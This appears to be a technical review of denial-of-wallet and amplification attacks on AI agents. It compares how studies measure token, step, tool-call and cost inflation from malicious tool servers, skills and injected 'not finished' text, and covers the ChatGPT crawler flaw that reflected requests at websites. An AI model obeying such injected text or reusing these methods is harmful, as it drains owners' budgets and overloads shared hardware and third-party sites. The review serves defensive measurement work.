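Attacks that inflate a model's output predate agents. In 2025, Kumar and colleagues' OverThink attack made reasoning models reason at great length before giving one answer. The maximum length of one response limited the damage. An agent produces a response at every step, so its limit is that maximum multiplied by the number of steps.

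Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, measured this for agents connected to a malicious tool server. They tested six models on 261 queries from ToolBench and 203 from BFCL, two established sets of tool-use questions. They ran each query with an honest server and with a malicious one, which prolonged the exchange but eventually returned the same result. Their measure was the average number of output tokens per query.

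The largest amplification factor was 658, for Mistral Large on BFCL, where the average rose from 87 tokens with an honest server to 57,255 under attack. The smallest was about 65.5, for Seed-32B on ToolBench, where the average rose from 1,298 to 85,037. The attack with the smallest factor produced almost 50% more tokens than the one with the largest. Across all combinations of model and test set, the averages under attack differed by a factor of at most 1.6, while those with an honest server differed by a factor of 15. A ranking of these models by amplification therefore mainly reflects how few tokens they produce with an honest server.

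The agents usually still answered correctly under attack. Zhou and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it produced the long exchange and the agent still solved the user's problem. Between 76.3% and 96.2% of queries met both conditions, compared with 83.8% to 100% that the agents answered correctly with honest servers. For Llama 3.3 70B on ToolBench, the figures were 96.2% and 98.1%, so someone monitoring only answer quality would have noticed almost nothing, even though the agent was writing 315 times as much.

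Zhou and colleagues ran the models on their own hardware, so they could also measure energy use, which rose by a factor of roughly 100 to 560. Energy use did not rise in proportion to output tokens, so token counts are an imperfect guide to computation. Llama on ToolBench had the largest increase in energy use, 561-fold, although its output grew only 315-fold. Mistral Large's output grew 658-fold, while its energy use grew 535-fold.

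The attack also used up processor memory, where a model keeps intermediate results in a key-value cache while it works on a text. At its peak, this cache was typically less than 1% full with honest servers and 35–74% full under attack. An ordinary workload on the same machines slowed to about half its normal speed, and in the worst case it fell from 4,001 tokens per second to 1,417. On shared hardware, some of the harm therefore falls on users who never connected the malicious tool, and the attacked agent's token count doesn't include it.

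These experiments ran in a simulator, with one tool per task and results prepared in advance. An agent with other tools may work around a tool that behaves oddly, or spend even more trying to.

### Counting input and output together

Several studies have attacked agents through skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an owner installs to prepare an agent for a certain kind of task. Zheng and Chen (2026), in *SKILLBLOAT*, rewrote 50 real skills to make the agent do a lot of unnecessary work. They tested each skill with Claude Code and Codex, with two models per program, and counted input and output tokens together.

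For each task, they reported the most expensive attack they had found. These maxima averaged between 5.42 and 10.15, depending on the model, and the highest was 75.86. The medians were lower, from 4.02 to 6.10. A judge model rated 80% to 92% of the tasks complete under these attacks, compared with 76% to 94% with the original skills. Completion rose for three of the four models, but differences of a few tasks out of 50 mean little.

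To calculate "average best amplification", Zheng and Chen divided the highest token use among about twenty attack runs by the average of three benign runs. Because token use varies by chance, this method would give a factor above 1 even for twenty runs of a harmless skill. It is hard to say how far above 1 the factor would be. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier work in which two identical runs differed by a factor of 30, but measured a spread of only 1.34 in its own repeats. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that the costliest tasks also vary the most from run to run.

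Some evidence suggests that chance does not explain most of the result. Zheng and Chen ran ten of the finished skills on new inputs, without selecting the highest values again, and the skills kept 92% of their original amplification on average. The test covered only one model, but amplification due mainly to chance should have shrunk much more.

In one trivial task, the agent had to sort the entries of a meditation log under four headings. With the original skill, GPT-5.5 in Codex ran three commands and used 38,410 tokens, at an estimated cost of $0.21. With the malicious skill, it ran 28 commands, made ten file edits and used just over a million tokens, at an estimated cost of $5.41. This was the highest factor for that model, 26.39. Across all 50 tasks, the cost rose from $133.34 to $464.31, a factor of 3.5, whereas the average of the 50 separate factors was 6.0. A cheap task with a large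 factor raises the average but adds little to the total cost, so 3.5 is the more useful figure for an owner budgeting for such an attack.

Dong, Feng and Wang (2026) installed a malicious skill in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and asked the assistant for the latest BBC headline. Their paper, *Clawdrain*, reports that the two successful attacks, run with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, multiplied token use by about 6 and 7. It defines amplification as a ratio of total session context, but also gives the input and output token counts. Each factor in brackets below is the count under attack divided by the benign count.

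| Session | Input tokens | Output tokens | Session context | Published factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 3,600 | 425 | 28,000 | 1 |
| First attack | 25,000 (6.9) | 14,000 (33) | 125,000 (4.5) | About 6 |
| Second attack | 25,000 (6.9) | 14,000 (33) | 190,000 (6.8) | About 7 |
| Third attack, no answer | 34,000 (9.4) | 28,000 (66) | 249,000 (8.9) | About 9 |

By Dong and colleagues' own definition, the first attack should have a factor of 4.5, not 6. More importantly, they contrast their result with the factors of 65 to 658 reported by Zhou and colleagues. They attribute the gap to their milder settings and to the agent's ability to write a script that did part of the extra work with fewer tokens. Both explanations are plausible, but much of the apparent gap is a difference of units, because Zhou and colleagues counted output tokens, and in output tokens the OpenClaw attacks have factors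 of 33 and 66. A revised version of *Clawdrain*, with three models, replaces the 6 to 7 with input-token factors from 2.74 to 16.40.

In the third attack, the agent decided that the skill was faulty, abandoned it and tried one alternative after another for more than 11 minutes. It never delivered the headline, but it used more tokens than in either of the attacks where it did. A study that excludes failed runs, or treats them as harmless, would leave out its most expensive case.

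Failures also affect the highest figures in *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which added 14 malicious tools to an agent's ordinary ones. The tools led the agent into loops, although each call looked reasonable by itself. Five models were tested in Qwen-Code, a coding agent, on seven programming problems that all five could normally solve. Total tokens rose by factors between 5.5 and 142.4, with the largest increase for MiniMax-M2, from 45,900 tokens to 6.5 million.

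Some of these runs ended only when they exhausted their budget, without producing an answer. Their amplification factor therefore depends on the limit the experimenters set, here 1,000 turns per session, as it does with the endless streams from network middleboxes.

Lee and colleagues also tested a simpler agent on science, mathematics and programming questions, where the factors stayed below 15. Most of the models were about as accurate on the science questions as before, even when they used ten times as many tokens. In programming, three models went from solving between 30% and 41% of the problems to solving fewer than 10%. This kind of attack often leaves the answer unchanged, but not always, and whether it does depends on the task as well as on the attacker's intentions.

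Running time did not rise in proportion to token use. GLM-4.6 used 101 times as many tokens in Qwen-Code but took 10 times as long, while DeepSeek-V3.2 used 5.5 times as many and took 7 times as long. The two attacks would look much more similar to an operator who monitors running time than to one who monitors token counts.

How to average the factors is also ambiguous. Lee and colleagues define amplification as the mean of the factors for the individual problems, but they calculate the figures in their main table by dividing the mean token count under attack by the mean without it. For Kimi-K2-Thinking this gives 10.9, whereas the mean of its seven separate factors is 13.9.

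The headline numbers from the five studies therefore answer different questions:

| Study | What it counts | What it divides by | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Input tokens | First call of the same session | Up to 14,293 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens | Same queries with an honest server | 65.5–658 |
| Zheng and Chen | Input plus output | Average of three runs with the original skill | 5.42–10.15 average best, 75.86 peak |
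| Dong and colleagues, first version | Session context | One benign session | About 6–7 |
| Lee and colleagues, Qwen-Code | Input plus output | Same problems without the malicious tools | 5.5–142.4 |

### Why tokens and dollars diverge

These token counts don't convert directly into money, because providers charge very different prices for different kinds of tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. A factor that adds all these tokens together counts a cached token the same as an output token, which costs 200 times as much at these prices.

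An attack that makes a model write therefore costs more per token than one that makes it re-read. If we apply the same five-to-one price ratio to the input and output counts from *Clawdrain*, ignoring any cache discount, the first two attacks multiply the cost by about 17, which is more than twice the published factor and half the factor by which output tokens grew.

Caching lowers the price of repeated input, but only up to the first point where a new prompt differs from an earlier one. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and 2 times the normal price to store it for an hour. Reading it back usually costs a tenth of the normal price, and less on some newer models.

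This affects the growth formula considerably. The table below applies the Claude Fable 5.2 prices to the earlier example, with P = 500, T = 1,000 and five-minute storage. It leaves out the model's output and ignores the minimum prompt length for caching.

| Model calls | Input tokens | CAF | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 100 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
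| 100 | 5,000,000 | 10,000 | $40.00 | $1.98 |

Going from 10 calls to 100 multiplies both the CAF and the uncached cost by 100, but the cached cost by only about 19. Caching keeps the quadratic term but lowers its price so much that it takes about 100 calls before re-reading old text costs as much as storing new text. For the same agent doing the same work, a CAF of 10,000 might therefore mean a bill of $40 without caching or $2 with it.

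Measurements confirm that the discount matters, though its effect is smaller. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) ran more than 500 sessions, with and without caching, in which agents answered research questions by searching the web. Caching reduced the total cost by about 80% for GPT-5.2, 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 46% for GPT-4o and 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the saving came from the 10,000-token opening prompt, which never changed. A hostile result is new text when it arrives, so the owner pays at least full price for the first reading and gets the discount only on later ones.

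Token counts and costs also diverge within a single comparison in the history experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Keeping old results instead of dropping them raised input tokens by 38% and cost by 22% with Groq, and by 46% and 36% with Mistral. These costs account for cache discounts, unlike the list-price figures that reached $3.404.

The $5.41 estimate for the meditation log also leaves out the discount for cached input. Zheng and Chen used a price of $5 per million input tokens, so a million tokens would cost about $5 even if none were output. Their estimate must therefore include the full price of everything the agent re-read. If nine tenths of the input had come from the cache at a tenth of the price, the bill would have been about $1.36. The benign run would also have cost less, so the amplification factor might have changed much less than the bill.

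Long histories can also make a bill grow faster than the token count. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists input tokens at $10 per million, or $1 per million if cached, with both prices doubled for prompts above 272,000 tokens. An attack that pushes a session over that threshold raises the price of every input token in the later calls, including the tokens in the owner's instructions.

Whether an agent gets the discount depends on how its developers wrote it. A time stamp near the start of the prompt is enough to lose it, because the prompt no longer matches the cached text from that point on. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 120 caching defects that developers had repaired in ten popular open-source agents, and 108 of them had produced no error message. In one agent, reassembling the opening prompt at every turn had raised costs by roughly 75% with no attacker present.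 The same hostile tool result can therefore cost two owners very different amounts, even if they use the same model and the agent takes the same steps.

In 23 of the 120 cases, the cache worked but the agent added up or displayed the cached tokens incorrectly. A dollar factor calculated from an agent's own cost display could be wrong for the same reason, so evaluators should check it against the usage the provider reports for each call.

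## Steps and tool calls

A token count measures how much text a model processed, but an agent also makes tool calls. Each call may put load on a database, use a paid service, write a file or open a ticket that someone has to handle. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) lists repeated side effects of this kind among the consequences of runaway agents, along with the cost of the model calls.

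Token counts don't measure these effects well. With caching, the tenth reading of a tool result can take very little compute, but a database that receives forty queries instead of four still has to process all of them.

Researchers count actions in several units. A step is usually one pass through the agent's loop. A model can request several tools in one step, so tool calls can outnumber steps. But in one assistant that Hou and colleagues examined, the program calls the model again whenever the reply is empty, with no limit on retries, so steps could accumulate without any tool calls.

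Counting steps or tool calls doesn't capture everything an agent starts. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system readily responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no end condition. Such a process may take one tool call to start and can then run for weeks. A count also gives every call the same weight, although sending a payment twice usually does more harm than checking a status forty times.

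### The step amplification factor

Xu and colleagues define the step amplification factor (SAF) as the number of steps an agent takes under attack (T′) divided by the number it takes in a benign run of the same task (T). An agent that normally finishes in 5 steps and takes 15 under attack has an SAF of 3. Ordinary work therefore has an SAF of about 1, whereas its cost amplification factor (CAF) can be 30 or more.

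The experiment measured the SAF for eight models on 60 tasks from GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require an assistant to browse the web, handle files and combine what it finds. Each task had ten kinds of injected text, all intended to convince the agent that it had not finished. Each combination was run five times, for a total of 3,000 attacked runs per model. Software generated the tool results, so no run became longer because a real web page had moved or a site had blocked the agent. The experiment therefore isolates the agent's decision to stop, but it can't show what the extra calls would have done to real services.

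The average SAF was 2.33. The table gives each model's average over the ten kinds of text, its lowest and highest results among the ten, and its result in a later experiment with an attack that adapted to the model and the task.

| Model | Prepared texts, average | Lowest and highest | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.50 | 3.08–4.13 | 3.87 |
| Grok 4 | 3.36 | 2.11–4.37 | 4.07 |
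| GPT-4o | 3.08 | 2.34–4.57 | 3.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.08 | 1.82–2.45 | 4.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.95 | 1.35–2.74 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.74 | 1.21–2.34 | 4.31 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.73 | 0.89–2.80 | 3.34 |
| GLM-5 | 1.31 | 1.00–1.72 | 2.61 |
| All eight | 2.33 | | 3.57 |

GLM-5 has a clearly lower factor than Gemini 3 Pro in Xu and colleagues' table, although they call Gemini 3 Pro the most resistant model in one passage. The factor depended more on the model than on the kind of text. Averaged over the models, it ranged only from 1.99 to 2.71 across the ten kinds of text.

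Three of the 80 results in the table are below 1, all for Kimi K2 Thinking (0.94, 0.94 and 0.89). In these cases the agent took fewer steps with the hostile text than without it. The differences are small, and one is well within the spread between tasks. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were correct, so a shorter run could mean the agent worked more efficiently or gave up.

Kimi's average of 1.73 also describes its behaviour poorly. Four kinds of text barely affected it or shortened the run, while five at least doubled the number of steps. An attacker who knew this would use the text with a factor of 2.80, just as a network attacker would choose the time servers with the longest responses.

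The SAF is a coarse measure when the benign run is short. In three examples that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, GPT-4o needed 4, 5 and 6 steps without an attack, so each extra step raises the SAF by 0.17 to 0.25. An SAF of 2.33 on a five-step task means about seven extra steps.

### What adaptation adds

The adaptive attack had up to 20 rounds per task, with up to three attempts per round. It raised the average SAF to 3.57 and more than doubled the number of steps in 86.3% of cases.

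The adaptive attack also changed the order of the models. Gemini 3 Pro had one of the lowest factors with the prepared texts and the highest under the adaptive attack. DeepSeek-R1's factor doubled, while that of GPT-4o mini, the most susceptible model in the first experiment, hardly changed. A ranking based on prepared texts may therefore not predict well how models compare against an attacker who can experiment.

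How much adaptation adds depends on the baseline. Xu and colleagues compare 3.57 with 2.61, their average when using the best prepared text for each model, and the improvement is 37%. If we instead use each model's highest result from the first experiment, the average is 3.14 and the improvement is 14%. Part of the drop from 3.14 to 2.61 is probably chance, because the highest of ten noisy results tends to be lower when repeated. Another likely reason is that the researchers fitted the texts to each task in the first experiment but apparently used more general versions in the second.

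The abstract and introduction also give a peak SAF of 25. Xu and colleagues don't say which model or task produced it, or how many steps the benign run took. The attacked run would have taken 50 steps if the benign run took 2, or 100 if it took 4. They mention a limit on steps per run but don't give its value, so the peak may reflect that limit.

The paper reports a token amplification factor of 3.93 for the adaptive attack, slightly higher than the SAF. The token factor is 1.10 times the SAF, apart from rounding, for all eight models and all six attack methods in the comparison. Such a constant ratio would be very unlikely if tokens had been counted separately. Tokens should also grow much faster than steps because the history is retained. In the earlier document search, going from 5 calls to 18 would multiply the input tokens by more than 9. The published token factor therefore seems to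 have been calculated from the step counts, in which case it adds no information to the SAF.

### Why checkable answers help

The attacks worked better on some tasks than others. One kind of text produced an average SAF of 3.58 on technology questions but only 1.68 on mathematics and logic. Another produced 3.71 on history and 1.68 on science. History questions were the most vulnerable overall. Each of these categories contained only eight or nine tasks, so these averages could change considerably with a different selection.

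Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how easily an agent can tell that it has finished. It can check a calculation by repeating it, and no text on a web page changes the result. For a question about a historical event, the agent has to decide how many sources are enough, and there is always another to consult.

One of their examples shows the difference within a single run. GPT-4o had to find which two capitals in a group of Asian countries are furthest apart. Without an attack, this took 6 steps. Under attack, it spent 17 steps searching websites for a table of distances. It then gave up, calculated the distances from coordinates and finished after 24 steps, with the same answer as in a much shorter run. There was a way to check the answer from the start, but the attack kept the agent from using it. A task's subject is therefore only a rough guide to its resistance to the attack.

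### Two baselines for the same attack

The SAF compares an attacked run with a benign one, but an attack can change more than one thing. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) separates two of these changes. It studies companies that sell online business software for a fixed subscription and let customers use an agent within it. The attacker is a customer, and the company pays for the agent's work.

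In Yu and colleagues' attack, the customer adds a tool and a request that make the end of the task depend on a background operation, such as updating a staff directory. The tool truthfully reports whether the operation has finished. The update may never finish while other people keep changing the directory, so the agent may keep checking. They therefore compare three conditions. The numbers are for a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, which had to create a channel in a team's workspace and post a message there.

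| Run | Added tool and request | Background updates | Median tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | Ongoing | 4 |
| Quiet | Yes | Finished | 5 |
| Churn | Yes | Ongoing | 40 |

The same 40 calls are ten times the clean baseline of 4 calls and eight times the quiet baseline of 5. The quiet baseline is 1.25 times the clean one because the added material leads to one extra status check even when nothing keeps the operation from finishing. The remaining factor of 8 comes from the ongoing updates.

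The choice of baseline can matter far more than this. Yu and colleagues also tested an attack modelled on *LoopTrap*, using strategies they specified by hand. It produced 40 calls whether or not the background operation had finished, so its factor is 10 against the clean run and 1 against the quiet run. The software company would want the first number, because it has to pay for all 40 calls. The second helps in finding the cause, but anyone who saw only that number would conclude that the attack had no effect.

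Harmless requests can also produce large amplification factors. In a control run, the researchers added an unrelated request for a payroll function that the available tools did not offer. The agent searched for it and made 25 to 27 tool calls, more than six times the clean baseline, without ever using the attacker's tool.

Benign runs can also contain wasted steps. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a repeated tool call with the same arguments and the same result, and describes an ordinary run in which an agent made the same search three times because it had not marked a server as visited. Such repetition lowers the SAF by increasing its denominator. If an agent takes 10 steps, 4 of them useless, and an attack adds 20 more, the SAF is 30 ÷ 10 = 3. If the developers remove the useless steps and the attack still adds 20, the SAF rises to 26 ÷ 6 ≈ 4.3, even though the agent now takes fewer steps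 both with and without the attack. Reporting the number of added steps alongside the ratio avoids this problem.

### Results across business tasks

Yu and colleagues tested four models on selected tasks from five benchmarks of enterprise work, including IT support and customer service. The 20 factors range from 1.38 to 60, with a geometric mean of 10.30. Their ordinary average is higher, at 19.8, because very large factors affect it more. By model, the geometric mean was 19.30 for Qwen3.8-27B, 17.75 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 8.07 for Nemotron 3 Super and 4.07 for Claude Sonnet 5.

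These figures come from successful attacks on chosen tasks, so they don't show what a typical attempt would achieve. For up to 12 of the 20 factors, Yu and colleagues used the largest number of calls in any attacked run instead of the median. Some factors use a clean baseline and others use a quiet one.

The largest factor in the study, 93.88, comes from outside this group and uses a different count, the number of requests to apps' programming interfaces. On AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, Claude Sonnet 5's requests rose from 29 to 2,722.5, the median of two runs. The experimenters had limited the agent to 60 interactions with the simulation, but this did not cap the load on the apps, because one interaction can be a piece of code that makes many requests. The agent must have made at least 45 requests per interaction on average.

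Yu and colleagues also compared calls with tokens in 12 attacked runs, three for each of four combinations of model and task. Calls rose 7- to 10-fold, and total tokens rose by a median factor of 8.70. But when they counted only the longest prompt, once, and added the model's output, as a rough allowance for cached text, the token factor fell to 1.62. A company with very effective caching might therefore see only a modest rise in token use while its servers answered seven to ten times as many calls.

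### How a cap sets the factor

Qwen3.8-27B stopped at 40 calls because the experimenters had limited it to 40 turns. In another test of the same task, with different added material and a limit of 200 iterations, it went from 5 calls to 200 in all three repetitions. Measured against a quiet run of 5 calls, the factor was 8 in the first test and 40 in the second, an increase in proportion to the limit.

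If an attacked run would need N calls to finish, the limit allows M and the benign run takes T, the measured factor is

min(N, M) ÷ T.

No attack can produce a factor above M ÷ T. When a run reaches the limit, N is unknown and the result is a lower bound on the factor of an unlimited run. Statisticians call such data censored. The same problem arises when a medical study ends while some patients are still alive, because their survival times are known only to exceed the length of the study.

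When all the models being compared reach the time limit under attack, their amplification factors differ only because their baselines differ. Yu and colleagues timed the four models on a command-line task in which the experimenters' software stopped the agent after a fixed time. Three of the attacked runs ended at about 1,200 seconds, including the time needed to shut them down. The ordinary task took Claude Sonnet 5 about 22 seconds, Nemotron 23 and DeepSeek 30, which gives factors of 53.48, 51.76 and 39.34. Claude has the highest factor only because it was the fastest at the ordinary task.

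Changes in the limit and the baseline can also combine. On a task of merging text files, Qwen went from 8 calls to 51 under a limit of 50 turns, a factor of 6.38. In a later test with a limit of 100 turns, it went from 5.5 calls to 101, a factor of 18.36. Doubling the limit accounts for a factor of 2 in the increase from 6.38 to 18.36, and the lower baseline accounts for the rest.

When Yu and colleagues stopped the background updates after ten changes, the agent made 37 calls, detected that the operation was complete and ended normally. The resulting factor, 37 ÷ 5 = 7.4, is close to the 8 measured with ongoing updates, but it is more informative because it measures the whole effect of the disturbance. The run with ongoing updates might have continued indefinitely, so its factor depends on when the experimenters stopped it.

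Most of the enterprise results are of the second kind. In 11 of the 20 cases, the agent reached its execution cap. In another four, the test software was set to report the operation as complete after 30 status checks. The attacked agent stopped on its own in only the remaining five, with factors between 2.67 and 8.50. The geometric mean of 10.30 therefore depends heavily on the limits in each benchmark, which ranged from 40 model turns to 200 steps.

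Other studies have the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues did not keep a record of the turn limit for their main sessions, so we cannot tell whether the session with a CAF of 14,293 ended by itself. Zhou and colleagues tested limits on calls and tokens. They found that the limits bounded the worst-case cost, but attacked runs tended to use everything the limits allowed.

Developers can change the limit unintentionally through their choice of framework, the ready-made software on which they build an agent. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compares three agent programs, two of which allow 40 rounds or turns. The third uses LangGraph, whose default limit is 25 "supersteps". LangGraph counts the model's reply and the tool calls that follow as separate supersteps, so the default limit allows only about 12 rounds of tool calls. For a task that normally takes 5 rounds,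 the highest possible amplification factor would be 8 with the first two programs and about 2.4 with the third, even with the same model and attack.

Some agents, like the endless network loops, have no effective limit. Hou and colleagues searched the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects that could continue without limit. The frameworks behind these projects offer limits, but developers can leave them out, set them wrongly or apply them to the wrong loop. For example, a limit on an inner agent does not stop an outer program from starting that agent repeatedly. The researchers examined code and did not run attacks, so they did not show that any of these loops had continued without limit. Their scanner may also have missed some loops.

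A capped result can still be what an owner needs. A company that limits its agents to 40 turns and measures a factor of 8 knows the largest increase in turns that this attack can cause on that task under its present settings. The number is misleading if someone applies it to an agent with a different limit or treats it as a property of the model.

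## Requests sent to outside parties

A cap on an agent's turns limits its owner's bill but may do little to protect the services the agent contacts, as in Yu and colleagues' test with simulated apps. When those services belong to someone who has no dealings with the agent or its owner, the situation closely resembles a network reflection attack. The best-documented real example is a flaw in ChatGPT's web crawler that German security researcher Benjamin Flesch reported in January 2025.

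### The ChatGPT crawler flaw

The crawler fetches web pages on ChatGPT's behalf. Flesch found that anyone could send OpenAI a list of web addresses and the crawler would immediately request all of them. According to his advisory, which the AI Incident Database (2025) reproduces, OpenAI did not limit the length of the list or check whether its entries led to the same website. A single message could therefore direct thousands of simultaneous requests at one site. This was an ordinary web-service bug in an AI product, and simpler than an attack on an agent's loop, because no language model had to read hostile text or decide whether to continue.

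Qrator quotes an estimate by The Register, a technology news site, that an attacker could turn one message into "20 to 5,000 or more" requests every second. The crawler made one request per address, so these numbers are possible lengths of the address list. Flesch's demonstration triggered 50 requests. According to dev.ua's *The ChatGPT crawler can be used for a DDoS attack* (2025), he thought the flaw might not be enough for a powerful attack but was still a threat.

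The advisory rates the flaw 8.6 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale for the severity of software flaws. An attacker could exploit it over the internet without difficulty, special access or any action by a user. The score also reflects a "changed scope", meaning that the harm falls on a system other than the flawed one. This component corresponds to reflection, and without it the score would be 7.5. No component measures amplification, so the score is 8.6 whether one message produces 20 requests or 5,000, as long as the effect on the victim's availability counts as high.

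Flesch tried to reach OpenAI through its bug-reporting platform, by email, through its pages on the code-sharing site GitHub, and through its privacy and support staff. He was told in reply to one email that the security mailbox was no longer in use, and the privacy and support teams sent what he described as AI-written answers pointing to a help page. Microsoft, whose cloud servers sent the requests, answered one report with "case closed". He also tried Cloudflare, which handles ChatGPT's incoming web traffic, but staff at the reporting platform HackerOne refused to forward his report. By 10 January neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had acknowledged the flaw. OpenAI still had not acknowledged it on 20 January, when Dataconomy (2025) covered the story after The Register.

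OpenAI disabled the vulnerable function later that month. In CyberScoop's *‘Severe’ bug in ChatGPT’s API could be used to DDoS websites*, Flesch says the companies ignored or dismissed his reports until news outlets covered them. The dates fit his account, but they don't prove that the press coverage led to the fix.

Flesch recommended limiting the length of the list, removing duplicates and limiting the rate of requests, according to SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT API vulnerability could enable large-scale DDoS attacks, security researcher warns* (2025). A maximum length would have capped the requests per message, but an attacker could have sent more messages. Only a limit on how often the crawler contacts any one site would have protected a victim directly.

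### Requests, packets and bytes

The factor of 5,000 is close to the maximum of 5,500 that Rossow calculated for time servers, but a larger effect required a longer message to ChatGPT's crawler, because the message had to contain every address. The attacker's request to a time server was always 8 bytes, however long the answer.

Suppose the list has n addresses of a bytes each, the rest of the message takes h bytes, and each request from the crawler takes r bytes. The bandwidth amplification factor is then

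n × r ÷ (h + n × a).

As the list gets longer, this approaches r ÷ a. No published measurements of these sizes seem to exist, so the table assumes round figures of 50 bytes per address, 500 for the rest of the message and 500 for each crawler request.

| Addresses in the list | Attacker sends | Victim receives | Ratio of requests | Ratio of bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 bytes | 500 bytes | 1 | 0.9 |
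| 20 | 1,500 bytes | 10,000 bytes | 20 | 6.7 |
| 5,000 | 250,500 bytes | 2,500,000 bytes | 5,000 | 10.0 |

Under these assumptions, the ratio of requests for the longest list is 500 times the ratio of bytes. If the crawler opened a new encrypted connection for each request, the extra messages could raise the ratio of bytes several-fold, but it would stay far below 5,000. The packet amplification factor would fall between the two ratios. The longest list would fill about 170 packets, so if each visit by the crawler took ten packets, the factor would be a little under 300.

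All of these ratios leave out the victim's replies. The crawler makes a real connection and requests a page, so the site has to generate and send it. Chen, Canini and colleagues report a median size of 158 kilobytes for the public homepages they measured in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026). Five thousand copies of a page that size would total 790 megabytes, more than 3,000 times what the attacker sent, if the crawler downloaded every copy in full.

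The most useful number therefore depends on what the victim runs out of first. An attacker who sent the longest list once a second would need about 2 megabits per second. The victim would receive 20 megabits per second, well below the 100 that Cloudflare considers enough to overwhelm a server. But it would have to send more than 6 gigabits per second in reply. For a site that builds each page from a database, the number of requests may matter more than either figure. So the published ratio is a reasonable measure of the victim's work, but it isn't comparable to a bandwidth amplification factor.

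### Flooding a mailbox through web forms

Automated programs could make innocent websites send unwanted traffic to a third party long before AI agents existed. *Untraceable Email Cluster Bombs* (Jakobsson and Menczer, 2003) describes a program that enters a victim's email address in thousands of web forms, such as newsletter sign-ups, so that each website emails the victim. As with forged network addresses, the attack works because the website cannot verify that the address belongs to whoever entered it.

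They tested this on their own temporary accounts, with attacks that used 514, 1,026, 2,050 and 3,911 forms. They counted an account as disabled once its inbox held 2 megabytes, a typical limit at the time. Their program filled in about 116 forms per minute, so the largest attack would have taken about 34 minutes. In that attack, the inbox filled up before the program finished. In the three smaller attacks, it filled up well after the program stopped, because newsletters, reminders and spam kept arriving.

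The attacker's effort grows with the number of websites, just as the message to ChatGPT's crawler grew with the number of addresses. But one form can produce many emails, so the amplification factor rises for as long as the newsletters continue. The harm also grew faster than the effort. According to a curve that Jakobsson and Menczer fitted to their four attacks, doubling the number of forms cut the time to fill the inbox to about a ninth. This is probably because the immediate replies alone filled the inbox in the largest attack, while the smaller attacks depended on later messages. Four attacks are too few to establish the exact relationship, but the amplification factor alone clearly isn't enough to judge the danger to a victim with a fixed capacity.

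The usual safeguard, an email asking the recipient to confirm the subscription, adds to the flood. Jakobsson and Menczer proposed that the website wait for the user to send the first email instead. A crawler has no equivalent way to check that a site's owner wants its visit. A site's robots.txt file lists the pages that automated visitors may read, but it is a standing rule and doesn't confirm any particular request.

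### Ordinary traffic from agents and crawlers

To recognise an attack, a site owner needs to know how AI services normally behave. *FP-Agent (2026)* distinguishes crawlers that collect training data, crawlers that build search indexes, crawlers that fetch pages for an assistant, and browsing agents that operate a website much as a person would. Most published traffic figures combine several of these categories. According to *terms.txt (2026)*, the security company Imperva classified more than 53% of its customers' web traffic in 2025 as automated, and Cloudflare did the same for 57.5% of page requests in June 2026, but neither company separated agents from other automated traffic.

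Between September and November 2026, Chen and colleagues asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI about pages on two websites of their own and logged the resulting requests to those sites. Each question named one page.

| What the website did | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned a normal page (median) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Reported an overload and asked for a ten-second wait | 3–4 | 1 | 5–7 |
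| Reported that the page did not exist | 1 | 1 | 4–7 |
| Redirected the visitor endlessly | 2 | 10 | 57–77 |

The last three rows give the range over six runs. None of the services followed the website's instruction to wait ten seconds and then retry. OpenAI's fetcher retried too early, Anthropic's did not retry, and xAI's sent its usual overlapping requests. Overloading a site can therefore lead to more requests. The counts for endless redirects depend on when each fetcher stops following them. The xAI figure is consistent with six or seven parallel fetchers that each stopped after about ten steps.

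The number of requests is again a poor guide to the number of bytes. The xAI model used only the first half megabyte of a long page, but its fetcher downloaded the whole page each time. With six requests, one question about a 2-megabyte page would make the site send about 12 megabytes.

Broader questions can lead to more fetches. Chen and colleagues cite another 2026 study, of ChatGPT and Claude, in which one question could trigger 10 to 40 fetches. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) analysed about 14,000 real conversations and found that Perplexity's Sonar visited about ten relevant pages per query, while 24% of GPT-4o's answers and 34% of Gemini's involved no explicit fetch. When such fetches go to different websites, each site receives only a few.

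Reusing stored copies of pages can bring the factor below 1. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI reused a fetched page for about 30 minutes, and Anthropic and xAI did so for a day or more, even when a different customer asked. If a thousand people ask the same service about one page within half an hour, the site might receive only one request.

Even so, ordinary use can look like an attack. Fastly, which delivers web content for customers, recorded up to 39,000 requests per minute from assistants' fetchers, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on 19 August that this peak hit a single site. That is 650 requests per second, well within the range quoted for the ChatGPT flaw, but Fastly did not attribute it to malice. No one can calculate an amplification factor from this peak without knowing how many user questions prompted the requests.

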